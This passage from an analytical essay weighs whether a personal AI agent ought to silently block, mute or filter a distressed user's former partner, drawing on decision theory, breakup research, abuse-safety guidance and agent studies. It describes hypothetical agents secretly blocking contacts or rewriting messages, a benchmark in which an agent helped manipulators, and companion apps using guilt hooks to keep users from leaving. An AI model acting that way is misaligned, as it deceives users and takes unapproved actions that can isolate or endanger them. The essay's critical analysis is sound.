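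Research on breakups is closer to her situation. *Mispredicting distress following romantic breakup* (Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, 2008) compared people's predictions of their distress with what they reported after a breakup. According to Live Science's *Breaking Up Not So Hard, Study Finds*, 26 students went through a breakup within six months and recovered in about ten weeks, roughly half the time their predictions implied. They overestimated only their initial distress, and were about right on how fast it would fade. Those who were more in love, or had played less of a part in ending the relationship, made the least accurate predictions. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) describe a similar result, in which people who had never had a breakup underestimated how happy others were about two months after one.

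The case for permanently blocking Colin depends partly on a forecast that contact with him will keep hurting Ruth, and these studies suggest that people overestimate this kind of hurt. They are only indirect evidence about Ruth, because the students were making predictions about a future breakup and hers has already happened. They also offer little evidence about the threat variant, where her fear may be accurate.

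*The Behavioral Factors That Influence Person-Centered Social Care*, a literature review, gives some support to letting a calm agent decide for an upset user. It reports that people in distress tend to make impulsive decisions, which they are more likely to regret, and suggests that an additional decision-maker may help in a crisis. But people who decide for others also make mistakes. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that they may project their own preferences onto patients, and that they rate patients' quality of life lower than the patients themselves do. Carers and people with dementia agreed more about present health than about imagined future states. An agent has no mood to project onto Ruth, but where it lacks information about her it would have to fall back on what most people want. If lasting decisions should wait until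 Ruth's strong feelings pass, that includes decisions the agent makes for her.

### The decision rule

Since the feeling leaves Ruth's wish uncertain, the agent has to choose under uncertainty whether to wait, ask or act. Premise 3 holds that acting at once does more good than asking. Four quantities determine whether that is true:

- p is the probability that Ruth wants the action.
- G is the gain if the agent acts and she wants it.
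- L is the loss if the agent acts and she does not want it.
- c is the cost of asking her, including the interruption.

Waiting has a value of 0, and the other options are measured against it. If the agent asks, it acts only when she says yes, so asking produces G with probability p, and c is subtracted whatever she answers. If it acts without asking, it produces G with probability p and causes L otherwise.

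Value of asking = pG − c

Value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L

Asking is better than waiting when pG − c > 0, which means p > c/G. Acting is better than asking when pG − (1 − p)L > pG − c. The pG terms cancel, leaving (1 − p)L < c, so p must exceed 1 − c/L. If the agent cannot ask, acting is better than waiting when pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(G + L).

However large G is, it does not affect the choice between acting and asking, because Ruth gets the same benefit from the block if she is asked and says yes. Skipping the question is justified only if the burden of asking is greater than the expected harm of a mistake. If that burden exceeds GL/(G + L), asking is not worthwhile at any probability.

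This rule goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes LookOut, an assistant for the email and calendar program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the system did and what the user wanted, then plotted each option's expected value against the probability as a straight line. The best option changes where the lines cross. The version above is a simple case in which waiting always has a value of 0 and asking carries the same penalty whether or not the user wants the action.

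Horvitz saw that the thresholds depend on circumstances. The system should be surer before it acts when the user is deep in another task, because unwanted help then does more harm, but it can act when less sure if the user is in a hurry and going without help would be worse. Users of LookOut could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. They could also see its mistakes, because a wrong guess put an unwanted calendar window on the screen, which they then closed. If an agent wrongly blocked Colin, however, Ruth would see only that he had gone quiet.

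### Ten thousand evenings

The probability p depends heavily on how common the situation is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents monitor their users' messages on 10,000 evenings, and that 200 of these (2%) involve real distress about a contact. The detector catches 80% of the 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of the distressed users, 40% want the contact blocked, and nobody else does.

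| Evenings | Number | Alarms | Alarms where the user wants a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real distress about a contact | 200 | 160 | 64 |
| No such distress | 9,800 | 490 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 650 | 64 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms are correct, a precision of about 25%. The detector misclassifies a small share of ordinary evenings, but there are so many of them that they produce most of the alarms. Fewer than half of the distressed users want a block, so p after an alarm is 64/650, or about 10%.

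A company could call this detector 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 evenings correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate. For this reason, in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey that proposes a common framework for agents that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) want researchers to report first how common the need is, and then to count false interventions per hour or session. The invented detector would raise about 24 alarms a year for one user. About 18 would be false, and she would want a block after two or three.

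Now let G be 10, L be 20 and c be 0.5, so that a wrong block is twice as bad as a right one is good, and a question is a minor nuisance. The agent should then ask when p is between 5% and 97.5%. At 10%, asking has an expected value of about 0.5 per alarm, compared with about −17 for blocking without asking. Over all 650 alarms, asking yields a total of 315 and blocking yields −11,080.

Ruth's agent has more evidence than an alarm, because she typed that she can't take another message. If nine in ten people who type something like that are truly distressed about the contact, and 40% of those want a block, p rises to 36%. Even a perfect detector could only raise p to 40%, because it could not identify which of the distressed users want a block. Blocking Colin is better than waiting only if p is at least 67%, so better emotion inference cannot justify the block in this example, whether or not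 Ruth is available to answer. The agent would need evidence that she wants him blocked. The most obvious way to reach 97.5% is for Ruth to type "block him", but the block would then no longer be unilateral.

### What it is worth to be able to undo an action

Muting someone for a night does less damage than blocking them if the user didn't want it. Suppose the mute is easy to undo and L is only 2. The upper threshold then falls from 97.5% to 1 − 0.5/2, or 75%. The table gives the value of each option at several probabilities, with G still 10 and c still 0.5.

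| Probability that she wants it | Ask first | Act when L = 20 | Act when L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | −17 | −0.8 |
| 40% | 3.5 | −8 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 4 | 7.6 |
| 98% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

At 10%, even muting Colin, which is reversible, is worse than doing nothing. At 40%, muting him does some good, but asking does more. At 80%, muting him without asking is slightly better than asking, but blocking him is still worse than asking.

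Reversibility matters most when Ruth has put her phone down and cannot answer. Acting then only has to be better than waiting, and the threshold is 67% for the block but 17% for the mute. More people would probably want a mute than a block. If 80% of truly distressed users wanted a mute, p would be 72% after a sentence like Ruth's, far above the threshold. This is the strongest case for premise 3. The mute would still be hard to justify from an alarm alone, because p would be just under 20% and would fall below the threshold if the detector wrongly flagged 7% of ordinary evenings instead of 5%.

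L is low only if the agent tells Ruth about the mute. Even then, Tang and colleagues point out that a reversible action can still do harm. In the co-parent variant, undoing the mute doesn't change the fact that Ruth went a night without knowing her child had a fever.

One of Horvitz's design principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. Similarly, Ruth's agent might keep things quiet until eight, then ask her before extending the quiet.

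### When a question is a poor option

The formula for asking assumes that Ruth answers, but people often ignore prompts. Let r be the probability that she answers, and suppose the agent waits if she does not. Asking is then worth rpG − c, and acting is better than asking when p exceeds (L − c)/(L + (1 − r)G). If she answers half the time, the upper threshold drops from 97.5% to 78% for the block and from 75% to 21% for the mute. The lower threshold doubles to 10%. After a bare alarm, p is slightly below that, so the agent should wait.

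Users may ignore an agent's question because they don't want what it offers. In that case, their silence lowers p and weakens the case for simply acting, which the low figure for the mute otherwise suggests. LookOut treated silence this way. It waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Users may also reasonably ignore questions from a bad detector. Three-quarters of the invented detector's questions would reach people who were not distressed about anyone, and those people would soon learn to dismiss the questions.

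A question that brings Colin up again does the most harm when Ruth is most upset. If c were 5 instead of 0.5, the agent should ask about a block only when p was between 50% and 75%. It should never ask about a mute, because the question would do more harm than a mistaken mute. Premise 3 would then be true for the mute. But an agent would struggle to recognise when Ruth is that upset, since models are very poor at estimating how agitated people are. Asking a gentler question that doesn't mention Colin, such as "Quiet until eight?", may be safer than not asking.

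Timing also affects how much an offer of help disrupts the user. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on an email before they called up the scheduling tool, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. Those users were reading about meetings, and nobody knows how long someone needs after reading an upsetting message, such as a fifth one from a former partner.

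The wording of a question can influence the answer. If the agent asks Ruth, "Shall I block Colin?", she may say yes only because blocking is the one option it offers. Tang and colleagues warn that persuasive defaults can lead users to accept more of an agent's offers, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that the offers were good.

Finally, Ruth may answer honestly and regret it the next morning. Suppose that 40% of the users the agent asks say yes, and that 30% of those regret it at the full loss L. Asking about a block is then worth 0.4 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) − 0.5, or −0.1, which is slightly worse than waiting. Asking about a mute is still worth about 2.1. The possibility of regret is therefore a reason to ask about smaller actions, such as a mute, late at night. It is not a reason to act without asking, because Ruth could also regret a block she never agreed to, and the agent would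 be imposing the block on users who would have said no.

### Waiting, permission and rare disasters

Setting the value of waiting at 0 ignores the agent's chance to help later. In Tang and colleagues' framework, an agent can stay silent, ask, assist (with a suggestion or a draft, for example) or act, and staying silent keeps the other options open. By midnight Colin may have stopped, or Ruth may have typed something clearer. Suppose the agent can ask her at eight, with half the gain still available. Acting now is then better only if p exceeds 78% for the block and 21% for the mute, compared with 67% and 17% when waiting was worth nothing. If there would be nothing left to gain by morning, as in some emergencies, the original thresholds still apply.

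*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) divides waiting further, into monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining. In its example, an assistant notices a critical alert from work, a burst of messages about a school event, and signs that its user has not moved for hours. The work alert comes first, unless the school messages are about an injured child. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but the example suggests that the agent in the co-parent variant could hold back Colin's insults and let a message about a fever through. It would then be sorting messages by their content, which is easier to check than how Ruth feels.

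Tang and colleagues credit Horvitz with the comparison of doing nothing, asking and acting, and they extend it to any number of options. When each option's value is a straight line in p, the best choice can change only where two lines cross. They add that asking, assisting and acting do not always come in that order as p rises. In their framework, the agent keeps a record of what the user has verifiably permitted and may not take any action that the record does not cover. Under the simple rule, a lack of permission could only lower the value of acting, and a large enough gain would outweigh it. The agent may ask for permission but may not infer it from the user's behaviour. Without permission, Ruth's agent could not mute Colin even if it were 99% sure that she wanted it to.

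Tang and colleagues' other firm limit concerns severe harm. They would forbid an action if the chance of a loss above some limit was more than a small tolerance, however good the action was on average. An average loss of 20 could mean that every wrong block causes a loss of about 20, or that 99 in 100 cause a loss of 1 and the last causes a loss of 1,900, because the message that Ruth missed was a threat she needed to take to the police. The simple rule treats these cases alike. Someone still has to choose the limit and the tolerance.

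Estimating G and L may be the hardest part. The agent doesn't need an absolute scale for Ruth's welfare, because only the ratios between G, L and c matter, but it does need to know whether a wrong block is four or forty times as bad as a question. LookOut could check its guesses about what users wanted by seeing whether they opened the calendar. But an agent that blocks Colin doesn't learn what Ruth would have done with his next message, and one that stays silent doesn't learn whether she wanted help. Tang and colleagues note that an agent that learned only from visible acceptance would favour moments when people readily say yes and overlook other people who might have benefited.

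An agent may also be confident about the wrong thing. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues that measures of uncertainty cover only what a system already represents. If Ruth's agent treats the evening as a problem of unwanted messages, it can be 95% sure that she wants fewer of them while its calculation leaves out the custody dispute. Acting early can then remove the evidence of the mistake, because the message that would have revealed the dispute never reaches her. The paper draws on management research, according to which initiative works best where people can still correct a misstep. This is a second argument for reversible actions, and it holds even if the value for L is wrong.

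### How people respond to questions and unasked help

A direct test of premise 3 would randomly assign users to an agent that asks or one that acts, and compare how they fared over several months. There seems to be no such study for personal messages. Tang and colleagues tabulate thirteen studies and test sets for agents that offer help unprompted. Only two of them recorded outcomes for people. One had 12 participants use smart glasses for about an hour, and the other followed a classroom assistant through a semester with 1,508 students but could not link outcomes to individuals. Neither tested asking as an alternative. The only entry that compares asking with acting uses simulated users with vague programming tasks. Researchers often discuss the burden of questions but have hardly measured it.

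People can like help they didn't ask for. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ProAgent*, built an assistant for smart glasses that watches the user's surroundings and offers information, such as the next bus when she nears a stop or a price comparison while she shops. In a study with 20 participants, 85% were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life. That is encouraging, but these offers are more like suggestions than unilateral actions. A user who doesn't care about the bus can ignore the offer, and it doesn't cut anyone off from her. The researchers also tested whether existing models could tell when help was needed, and the models both offered unnecessary help and missed real needs.

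Research on couples gives a clearer idea of what an agent loses by not asking. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on how well people understand one another. In the last, people predicted how their romantic partner would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for an average of ten years. People given no special instructions got 4.9 of the 20 exactly right. Those who first spent five minutes imagining a day in their partner's life got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6.

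The people who had guessed rated their confidence at 7.3 out of 10, barely below the 7.6 of those who had asked. If agents resemble people in this respect, an agent's confidence about what Ruth wants would be a poor guide to whether it needs to ask her. However, the participants were judging opinions rather than wishes in a crisis, and no machine took part.

Participants who asked about only half of the statements became more accurate on those and no better on the rest. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so the improvement might carry over more between related ones. Still, if Ruth agrees to a quiet night, the agent should be slow to conclude that she would also agree to a block.

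## What blocking and filtering do to relationships and safety

Part of L, the loss from an action Ruth did not want, comes from what Colin does in response. A block changes what he believes about her, and what he does next depends on that belief. The agent can't work out his belief or his response from how Ruth feels.

### How a hidden block misleads both people

Suppose the agent blocks Colin's number at 11:40 p.m. and doesn't tell Ruth. BCSTH's *How to block phone numbers*, a guide from an association of transition houses in British Columbia, explains that the phone does not notify a blocked caller. His calls and texts stop getting through. He may still be able to leave a voicemail, but her phone won't alert her to it.

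The next morning, Colin texts an apology and offers to bring back some books that Ruth has been asking for. The text never arrives. By evening he has decided that she read it and chose not to answer. Ruth has noticed only that he has gone quiet, and she assumes that he is sulking or has calmed down. She has no reason to look for a missing message. A week later he gives the books away, and when she hears about it from a friend, she takes it for spite. Both of them now have what looks like good evidence for a false belief, which the agent's log of the undelivered text would correct.

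If Ruth had blocked Colin herself, he would have been right to think she had chosen not to reply, and she would have known how to unblock him. If the agent had instead muted him until eight, the apology would still have been on her phone in the morning, though she would have found it only if she knew to look.

Editing can mislead people for longer than blocking, because messages keep arriving and neither person notices a gap. Suppose Ruth has read only the softened summary of Colin's threat to take her to court. She answers, "Sure, let's find a time next week." Colin takes this as contempt and calls a lawyer.

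Ruth doesn't owe Colin a reply, and his disappointment is no reason for her to read abuse. But the hidden block gives him a message from her that she didn't choose to send and doesn't know about.

There seems to be no experiment in which an agent secretly cut contact between two people who knew each other. The closest evidence comes from research on people who ignore one another.

### What silence does to the sender

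Psychologists call ignoring or excluding someone ostracism. They often study it with Cyberball, a computer game in which players throw a ball to one another. *Goal adjustment processes as coping responses to a blocked goal* describes how the other players, which a program controls, stop throwing to some participants after a few throws. Researchers then compare these participants with others who keep getting the ball. Those left out feel pain, anger and sadness straight away, and this first reaction varies little from person to person. Later reactions vary much more. Some people try to win the others back, some withdraw, and some become aggressive. If an agent silences Colin, he will probably be hurt, but the Cyberball research can't predict how he will respond after that.

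Silence may also be worse than a plain refusal. *It is More than Thought that Counts* distinguishes ostracism, which is passive and implicit, from rejection, which is active and explicit. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* argues that people who want to limit hurt feelings and keep future contact possible should reject someone openly, because ostracism gives the other person no response at all. This is a prediction, based partly on research about couples in conflict. If it is right, telling Colin "Ruth isn't reading messages until eight" would be kinder than sending him nothing. But unless Ruth had approved the message, sending it on her behalf would be another unilateral action by the agent.

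Ghosting, or ending contact without explanation, is the everyday counterpart of Cyberball. *Translating and Validating the Ghosting Questionnaire (GHOST) into French* includes blocking in its definition. In *Resilience to ghosting?*, Langlais, Pons and colleagues (2026) tested whether ghosting disturbs sleep. They told 112 single students that they were joining a matchmaking study, then randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, 40 students texted for about two hours with a "match" who was actually a research assistant and who then stopped replying. Another 35 had a similar conversation that the assistant ended politely, and 37 received no messages. The students wore sleep-tracking rings and kept a sleep diary. The researchers found no effect of ghosting on either measure.

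This suggests that one unexplained silence from a near stranger does little harm overnight, though the study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a small one. Langlais and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which ghosting raised people's heart rate and blood pressure, but that study was small and the changes began to fade within a 15-minute session. They cite research in which self-esteem fell and stress and anxiety rose by similar amounts in people who had been ghosted and people whose partners had talked to them about the breakup. That is some evidence against the idea that silence is much worse than open rejection.

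These results suggest that Ruth's agent would do Colin little harm by muting him for one night. They are much weaker evidence about a permanent block, because Colin has known Ruth for years, while the students had exchanged an average of 22 messages with someone they had picked from a photograph.

### When the other person suspects an AI

An agent may shape what Ruth sends as well as what she receives. For example, it could take the anger out of her reply because it infers that she will regret sending it. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, reports that people tend to see less effort and authenticity in an emotionally important message, and to trust it less, when they believe an AI helped write it. They seem to object mainly to the sender handing over a personal effort to a machine. Much of this evidence comes from studies in which people judged hypothetical messages.

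Results from live conversations are more favourable. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, 219 pairs of people talked through a messaging app. The researchers randomised each person independently to be offered short suggested replies or not, so both, one or neither of a pair could use them. Because people who were offered suggestions used them more, the researchers could estimate the effect of using them, not just of seeing them. Using suggested replies improved how the two people saw each other, but people thought less of a partner they suspected of using them.

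The second result is harder to interpret than the first because the researchers randomised who got suggestions but could not randomise who came under suspicion, and people may suspect an AI because they already dislike a message. Still, the two results together suggest that an agent could improve the tone between Ruth and Colin as long as he doesn't know about it. If he found out, he might reinterpret every civil message she had sent him. The people in this experiment also chose which suggestions to send, but if the agent rewrote Ruth's reply without asking, she would be accountable for words she had never seen.

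*Human 2.0?* mentions another experiment, in which people whose conversations went badly tended to blame the AI. That could help Ruth, because Colin might forgive a missed message more easily if he knew that software had hidden it. But it could also make her harder to believe, because once Colin knows that she has an agent, he can't tell whether she chose not to reply or never saw his message, and anyone with an agent can use it as an excuse.

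### When the former partner has made threats

In the threat variant, Ruth is frightened of Colin with good reason, but organisations that support victims of abuse are wary of cutting off contact suddenly. *Youth Digital Safety Planning*, from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), warns that blocking an abuser can often escalate violence, because he may react to losing access to his victim. SPARC's *NEED HELP TODAY?*, a guide for stalking victims, says that stalkers sometimes move from calls and texts to turning up in person. *Secure your tech*, from the British charity Refuge, gives a similar warning about security changes in general, and Refuge offers to help victims make a safety plan first.

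A hidden block adds to this danger because Ruth can't prepare for Colin's reaction. A woman who decides to block a violent former partner can first arrange to stay with her sister or warn the neighbours. If the agent blocks him late at night without telling her, he could be at her door within an hour, before she knows he has been blocked.

Blocking also removes warning signs. BCSTH notes in its advice on harassing messages that some people stay in contact with an abuser because what he says and does helps them judge whether his behaviour will escalate. Blocking him on social media hides what he posts about them. The threat may continue after these signs disappear, because he can still try to reach them from another number or account.

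WomensLaw's *Abuse Using Technology* calls the wish to delete or block threatening messages understandable but asks survivors to consider first how doing so would affect their ability to document the abuse. A deleted message may be lost for good. BCSTH adds that blocking someone on social media can also remove access to earlier private conversations. A survivor who doesn't want to go to court now may later change their mind and need the messages as evidence.

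Specialists' advice on blocking varies. *Stalking Safety Planning*, from the US National Domestic Violence Hotline, lists blocking among the steps a stalking victim can take, but warns that the stalker might retaliate or open new accounts. Veritas Justice, whose advice the University of Sussex publishes, tells victims not to block a stalker's online channels. WomensLaw recommends keeping the evidence and stopping contact if it is safe. For NNEDV, blocking depends on whether it is safe and whether the survivor wants it. The University of Wolverhampton's *Blocking is not always the first step* suggests that in cases of stalking, coercive control or serious harassment, safety measures should sometimes be "planned carefully rather than applied automatically".

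Organisations that work with victims wrote this guidance for people, and it isn't based on experiments. NNEDV gives no figure for how often a block leads to violence, so an agent's designer can't quantify the risk. Specialists who can question a victim at length disagree about blocking, so an agent that has inferred only that she is frightened should not apply a single rule.

Blocking does protect some people. The case for it is strongest for a survivor who wants it, has saved the messages, doesn't need to stay in touch and has thought about how the other person will react. For her, blocking can end the abuse on that channel. She may also be safer if she never answers. The Hotline warns that a stalker is likely to take any reply as a sign that his tactics are working. A polite notice such as "Ruth isn't reading messages until eight" might spare Colin's feelings in the ordinary case, but it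 is a bad idea in the threat variant because it would be a reply.

Even the agent's report to Ruth could be dangerous. The *Guide to support clients thinking about leaving their abuser* (2025), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, recommends that a client use a separate safe device for sensitive planning and continue ordinary business on her known device to avoid alerting the abuser. If Colin can see Ruth's phone, he can also see a notification that her agent has blocked him. Telling her about an action normally lets her reverse it, but here the agent would need to know which device is safe.

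Several measures short of blocking Colin keep his messages without requiring the user to read them all. WomensLaw suggests silencing his notifications or sending his emails to a separate folder. BCSTH suggests a special ringtone, voicemail, call forwarding, or a second phone. TexasLawHelp's *Stalking Safety Planning* recommends getting a new number and letting calls to the old one go to voicemail to keep the messages as evidence.

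| Measure | Can Ruth see new messages? | What happens to the record | What Colin may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing his notifications | Yes, when she looks | She keeps it | Slower replies |
| Moving his emails to a folder | Yes, when she opens it | She keeps it | Slower replies |
| Keeping the old number for him alone | Yes, on that phone or by voicemail | She keeps it | Little, unless he learns of the new number |
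| Blocking him | No, apart from some voicemails | She may lose earlier conversations on some services | No notice, but he may work it out |
| Deleting his messages | Yes, if new ones arrive | She may lose it for good | Nothing directly |

An agent could do any of these, but even the ones that keep the record are risky if Ruth doesn't know about them, because a threat can't warn her if it's in a folder she has never heard of.

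It is uncertain whether current agents would take such risks into account. The closest test evaluated chatbots' advice. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, gave four chatbots 193 questions about abuse through technology, taken or adapted from research papers and online forums. Two were general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two were made for people facing partner violence. The researchers prompted all four to put survivors' safety first. Experts judged 81% of the responses ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked a critical safety warning. The researchers also surveyed 114 people who had experienced such abuse, and some objected that the responses ignored the possibility of escalation.

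These models are old, and each answered only once, with no chance to ask follow-up questions. Newer models may well do better. But a survivor can ignore bad advice or show it to an advocate before acting on it, and she can't do either once an agent has blocked someone for her.

### Filters that people have agreed to

These risks are not a reason to reject filters that people ask for. PEN America's *Blocking and Muting*, part of a manual on online harassment, explains that muting hides abusive content only from the person who mutes it, while blocking also limits what the abuser can see and do. A woman who receives forty insults a day can use these tools to keep her account without reading the insults. She knows what she has hidden, so a misunderstanding like the one about Colin's apology is much less likely. Software that recognises insults may also save her from listing the words to filter.

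Separated parents often can't block each other. BCSTH recognises that some people have to stay in contact with an abusive person about children, and TexasLawHelp advises stalking victims who share custody to plan with a professional. Co-parenting apps offer a middle course. OurFamilyWizard, for example, gives both parents a timestamped message record that neither can edit or delete and that either can show to a lawyer or a court. Its ToneMeter flags heated wording to the writer before the message is sent. Colin would see the warning and decide whether to rewrite, and Ruth would receive exactly what he sent.

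A filter on Ruth's side needs more care, because it changes what she sees after Colin has finished writing. Suppose that in the co-parent variant they agree to use one. The app immediately shows Ruth anything about the child's health, pick-up times or money. It hides insults behind the label "hidden: hostile remarks", which she can open. It never hides a threat, because she may need to act on it. Colin knows the filter exists and can mark a message as urgent. The app stores the original message unchanged, and both parents can read it and give it to their lawyers.

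With these terms, the filter avoids most of the harm in the hidden block. Colin doesn't mistake a delay for a refusal, and Ruth knows where to look. The filter can still make mistakes. "She's burning up and you don't even care" is an insult that contains news of a fever, so the app should show any message it can't separate cleanly. The agreement also needs a rule about the company that runs the app, which may also be able to read the originals. In the threat variant, negotiating with Colin could be dangerous for Ruth, so a filter she sets up alone is safer.

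### The same request from two different people

Cutting off a contact can protect someone or isolate her. For example, Ruth might live with a controlling partner and get upset whenever her sister writes to warn her about him. An agent that linked her distress to these messages and blocked her sister would help the partner, even though it had read Ruth's feelings correctly.

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests whether an agent can distinguish requests to manipulate someone from requests for help by people being manipulated. In 55 of its 110 prompts, the user wants to manipulate someone, for example by sending repeated messages to keep a person "emotionally hooked". In the other 55, the user is the target and asks, for example, what to do about someone who seems to be isolating them. A good agent should refuse the first kind of request and help with the second.

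The researchers tested OpenClaw, a personal agent, with simulated tools and no internet access. It ran on Llama 3.2, a language model on a local computer. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers and found harmful help in 69% of the responses to manipulators and 2% of the responses to people seeking protection. The researchers then tried two safeguards, a general instruction to be safe and a "gate", which is a program that checks each answer after the agent writes it. The judge model scores the answer from 0 to 3 for harmful assistance and for the risk that it would support a manipulative plan. If either score is 2 or more, or the judge detects one of several high-risk tactics, the gate replaces the answer with a short refusal. In the main test, the gate checked only answers to prompts that the researchers had already labelled as coming from a manipulator.

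The table shows the share of manipulators' requests that received harmful help, according to the original judge and a second model the researchers used as a check.

| Safeguard | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 36% |
| General safety instruction | 60% | 18% |
| Relationship gate | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the original judge's scores decided which answers the gate would remove, and the same judge then checked for harmful ones. A score near zero was almost guaranteed. The second judge's zero is better evidence, although a stock refusal is easy to recognise as harmless. The judges also disagreed widely about the agent without a safeguard. Three human annotators labelled 60 answers, and their agreement on whether an answer was harmful was also low, at 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0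 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on whether the agent had refused was 0.90.

Relying on labels is the larger problem for a real agent, which has to work out for itself who is manipulating whom. When Tan and colleagues applied the gate to every answer without using the labels, it stopped 38 answers to manipulators and one to a person seeking help. That person had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that no one else understood them. The gate blocked the agent's correct explanation of the danger because the explanation discussed the tactic.

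One mistake in 55 is a good result, but the purpose of the prompts is clearer than that of most people's requests. "Help me get her to stop talking to her sister" could come from a controlling partner or from a worried friend who knows that the sister is violent. Tan and colleagues also tested only what the agent wrote and left stored memories, tool calls and sent messages to future work, so nobody yet knows whether such a gate would catch the agent that blocks Ruth's sister.

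### A company's interest in who reaches the user

Companies that earn more when people spend longer in their apps have a conflict of interest if their agents also decide who can reach the user. When the agent keeps Colin or the sister from reaching Ruth, she may spend more of her evening talking to it. Even without intending this, a company that tests several versions of the agent and keeps the one people use most may end up with one that blocks too readily, because it measures the extra use but not the neglected friendships. A messaging company could have the opposite bias and let a hostile message through because an argument brings both people back to the app. A flat subscription weakens these incentives, though the company still wants the customer to renew.

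Companion apps provide some evidence of what products do to keep a user's attention. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion before saying it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and sorted the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used a tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as suggesting the user was leaving too soon, hinting at a secret or implying that the companion would suffer. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, used no such tactics in its 200 replies.

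These tactics kept people in the conversation longer. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each participant talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity explained part of this effect, but enjoyment did not. In a later experiment, people who read an exchange with the same hook were no more inclined to give up the app than people who read a neutral goodbye. A company that waited for customers to complain might therefore never learn of the problem.

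The study does not show that advertising causes the behaviour. Chai carried advertisements but had the lowest rate of the five apps, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate. Some of the apps also host user-created characters, so a clingy reply may come from the character's description or the model's training rather than a company's decision.

It also provides no evidence about whether an app would hide messages from other people or cut off a contact, because the researchers studied only conversations between one user and one companion. The study is relevant to Ruth's agent only in showing that commercial systems have resisted a user's wish to leave, just after she stated it, when her staying benefited the company. An agent that controls Ruth's messages could also act against her stated wishes for the company's benefit, and she would be less likely to notice a missing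 message than a clingy goodbye.

Outsiders could check for this kind of bias if companies recorded every contact their agents muted or blocked, showed users the list, and let independent researchers test whether time in the app rose afterwards. A rise would not prove bad faith, since someone free of harassment may enjoy her phone more. But if agents cut off supportive friends about as readily as abusive former partners, and app use rose in both cases, the company would struggle to present the blocks as protection.

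## Effects on the user's mental health

The gain G in the decision rule depends on whether hearing less from Colin would make Ruth feel better, tonight and over the following months. Even if she wants the action, it might not help her, because people sometimes want things that make them feel worse.

### Seeing less of a former partner

Much of the recent research on contact after a breakup is about social media. Marshall (2026), in *Social media observation of ex-partners is associated with greater breakup distress*, reports four studies with 762 participants in all. Dolan (2025), in *Social media surveillance of ex-partners linked to worse breakup recovery*, describes how Marshall carried them out.

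| Participants | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 194 adults, up to three months after a breakup | Survey, repeated six months later | Those who checked their former partner's Facebook page more were more distressed and jealous both times |
| 407 adults, up to a year after a breakup | Experiment in which people imagined the former partner's page, an acquaintance's page, or the former partner at work or school | Imagining the former partner's page caused the most jealousy |
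| 77 students in the UK | Diary for seven days | Seeing posts by chance went with a worse mood that day. Deliberate checking went with more distress that day and the next |
| 84 students in Canada | Diary for ten days | Deliberate checking again predicted more distress the next day |

In the diaries, the checking came before the next day's distress, which is some reason to think it contributed. But a bad spell lasting two days could produce the same pattern. The experiment avoids that problem by assigning people at random, though they only imagined the pages. Dolan suggests a trial that randomly assigns people to block or unfollow a former partner. Without such a trial, it is hard to say how much blocking helps the person who does it.

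Hiding Colin's posts from Ruth's feed would prevent chance sightings, which Marshall linked only to a worse mood on the same day. Preventing deliberate checking is more likely to benefit her, because the longer-lasting distress followed it, but the agent would have to interfere more, by stopping her from opening a page she had chosen to open.

Applying these results to Colin's messages is also an analogy. Marshall studied posts and profiles, which don't require a reply, and much of the distress she found involved jealousy. Ruth may not be jealous, just tired of being called a liar.

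*Unfollow your ex* (Lawson, 2026) reports Marshall's advice that muting or unfollowing a former partner can help, especially in the first few months. She is describing steps people can take themselves, but some need help taking them. *How social media makes breakups much worse* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2020) describes interviews with 19 people who had had an upsetting encounter online after a breakup. Even those who took every measure they could think of met reminders of the former partner, often several times a day. An agent that kept these reminders away for these users would be carrying out a decision they had already made.

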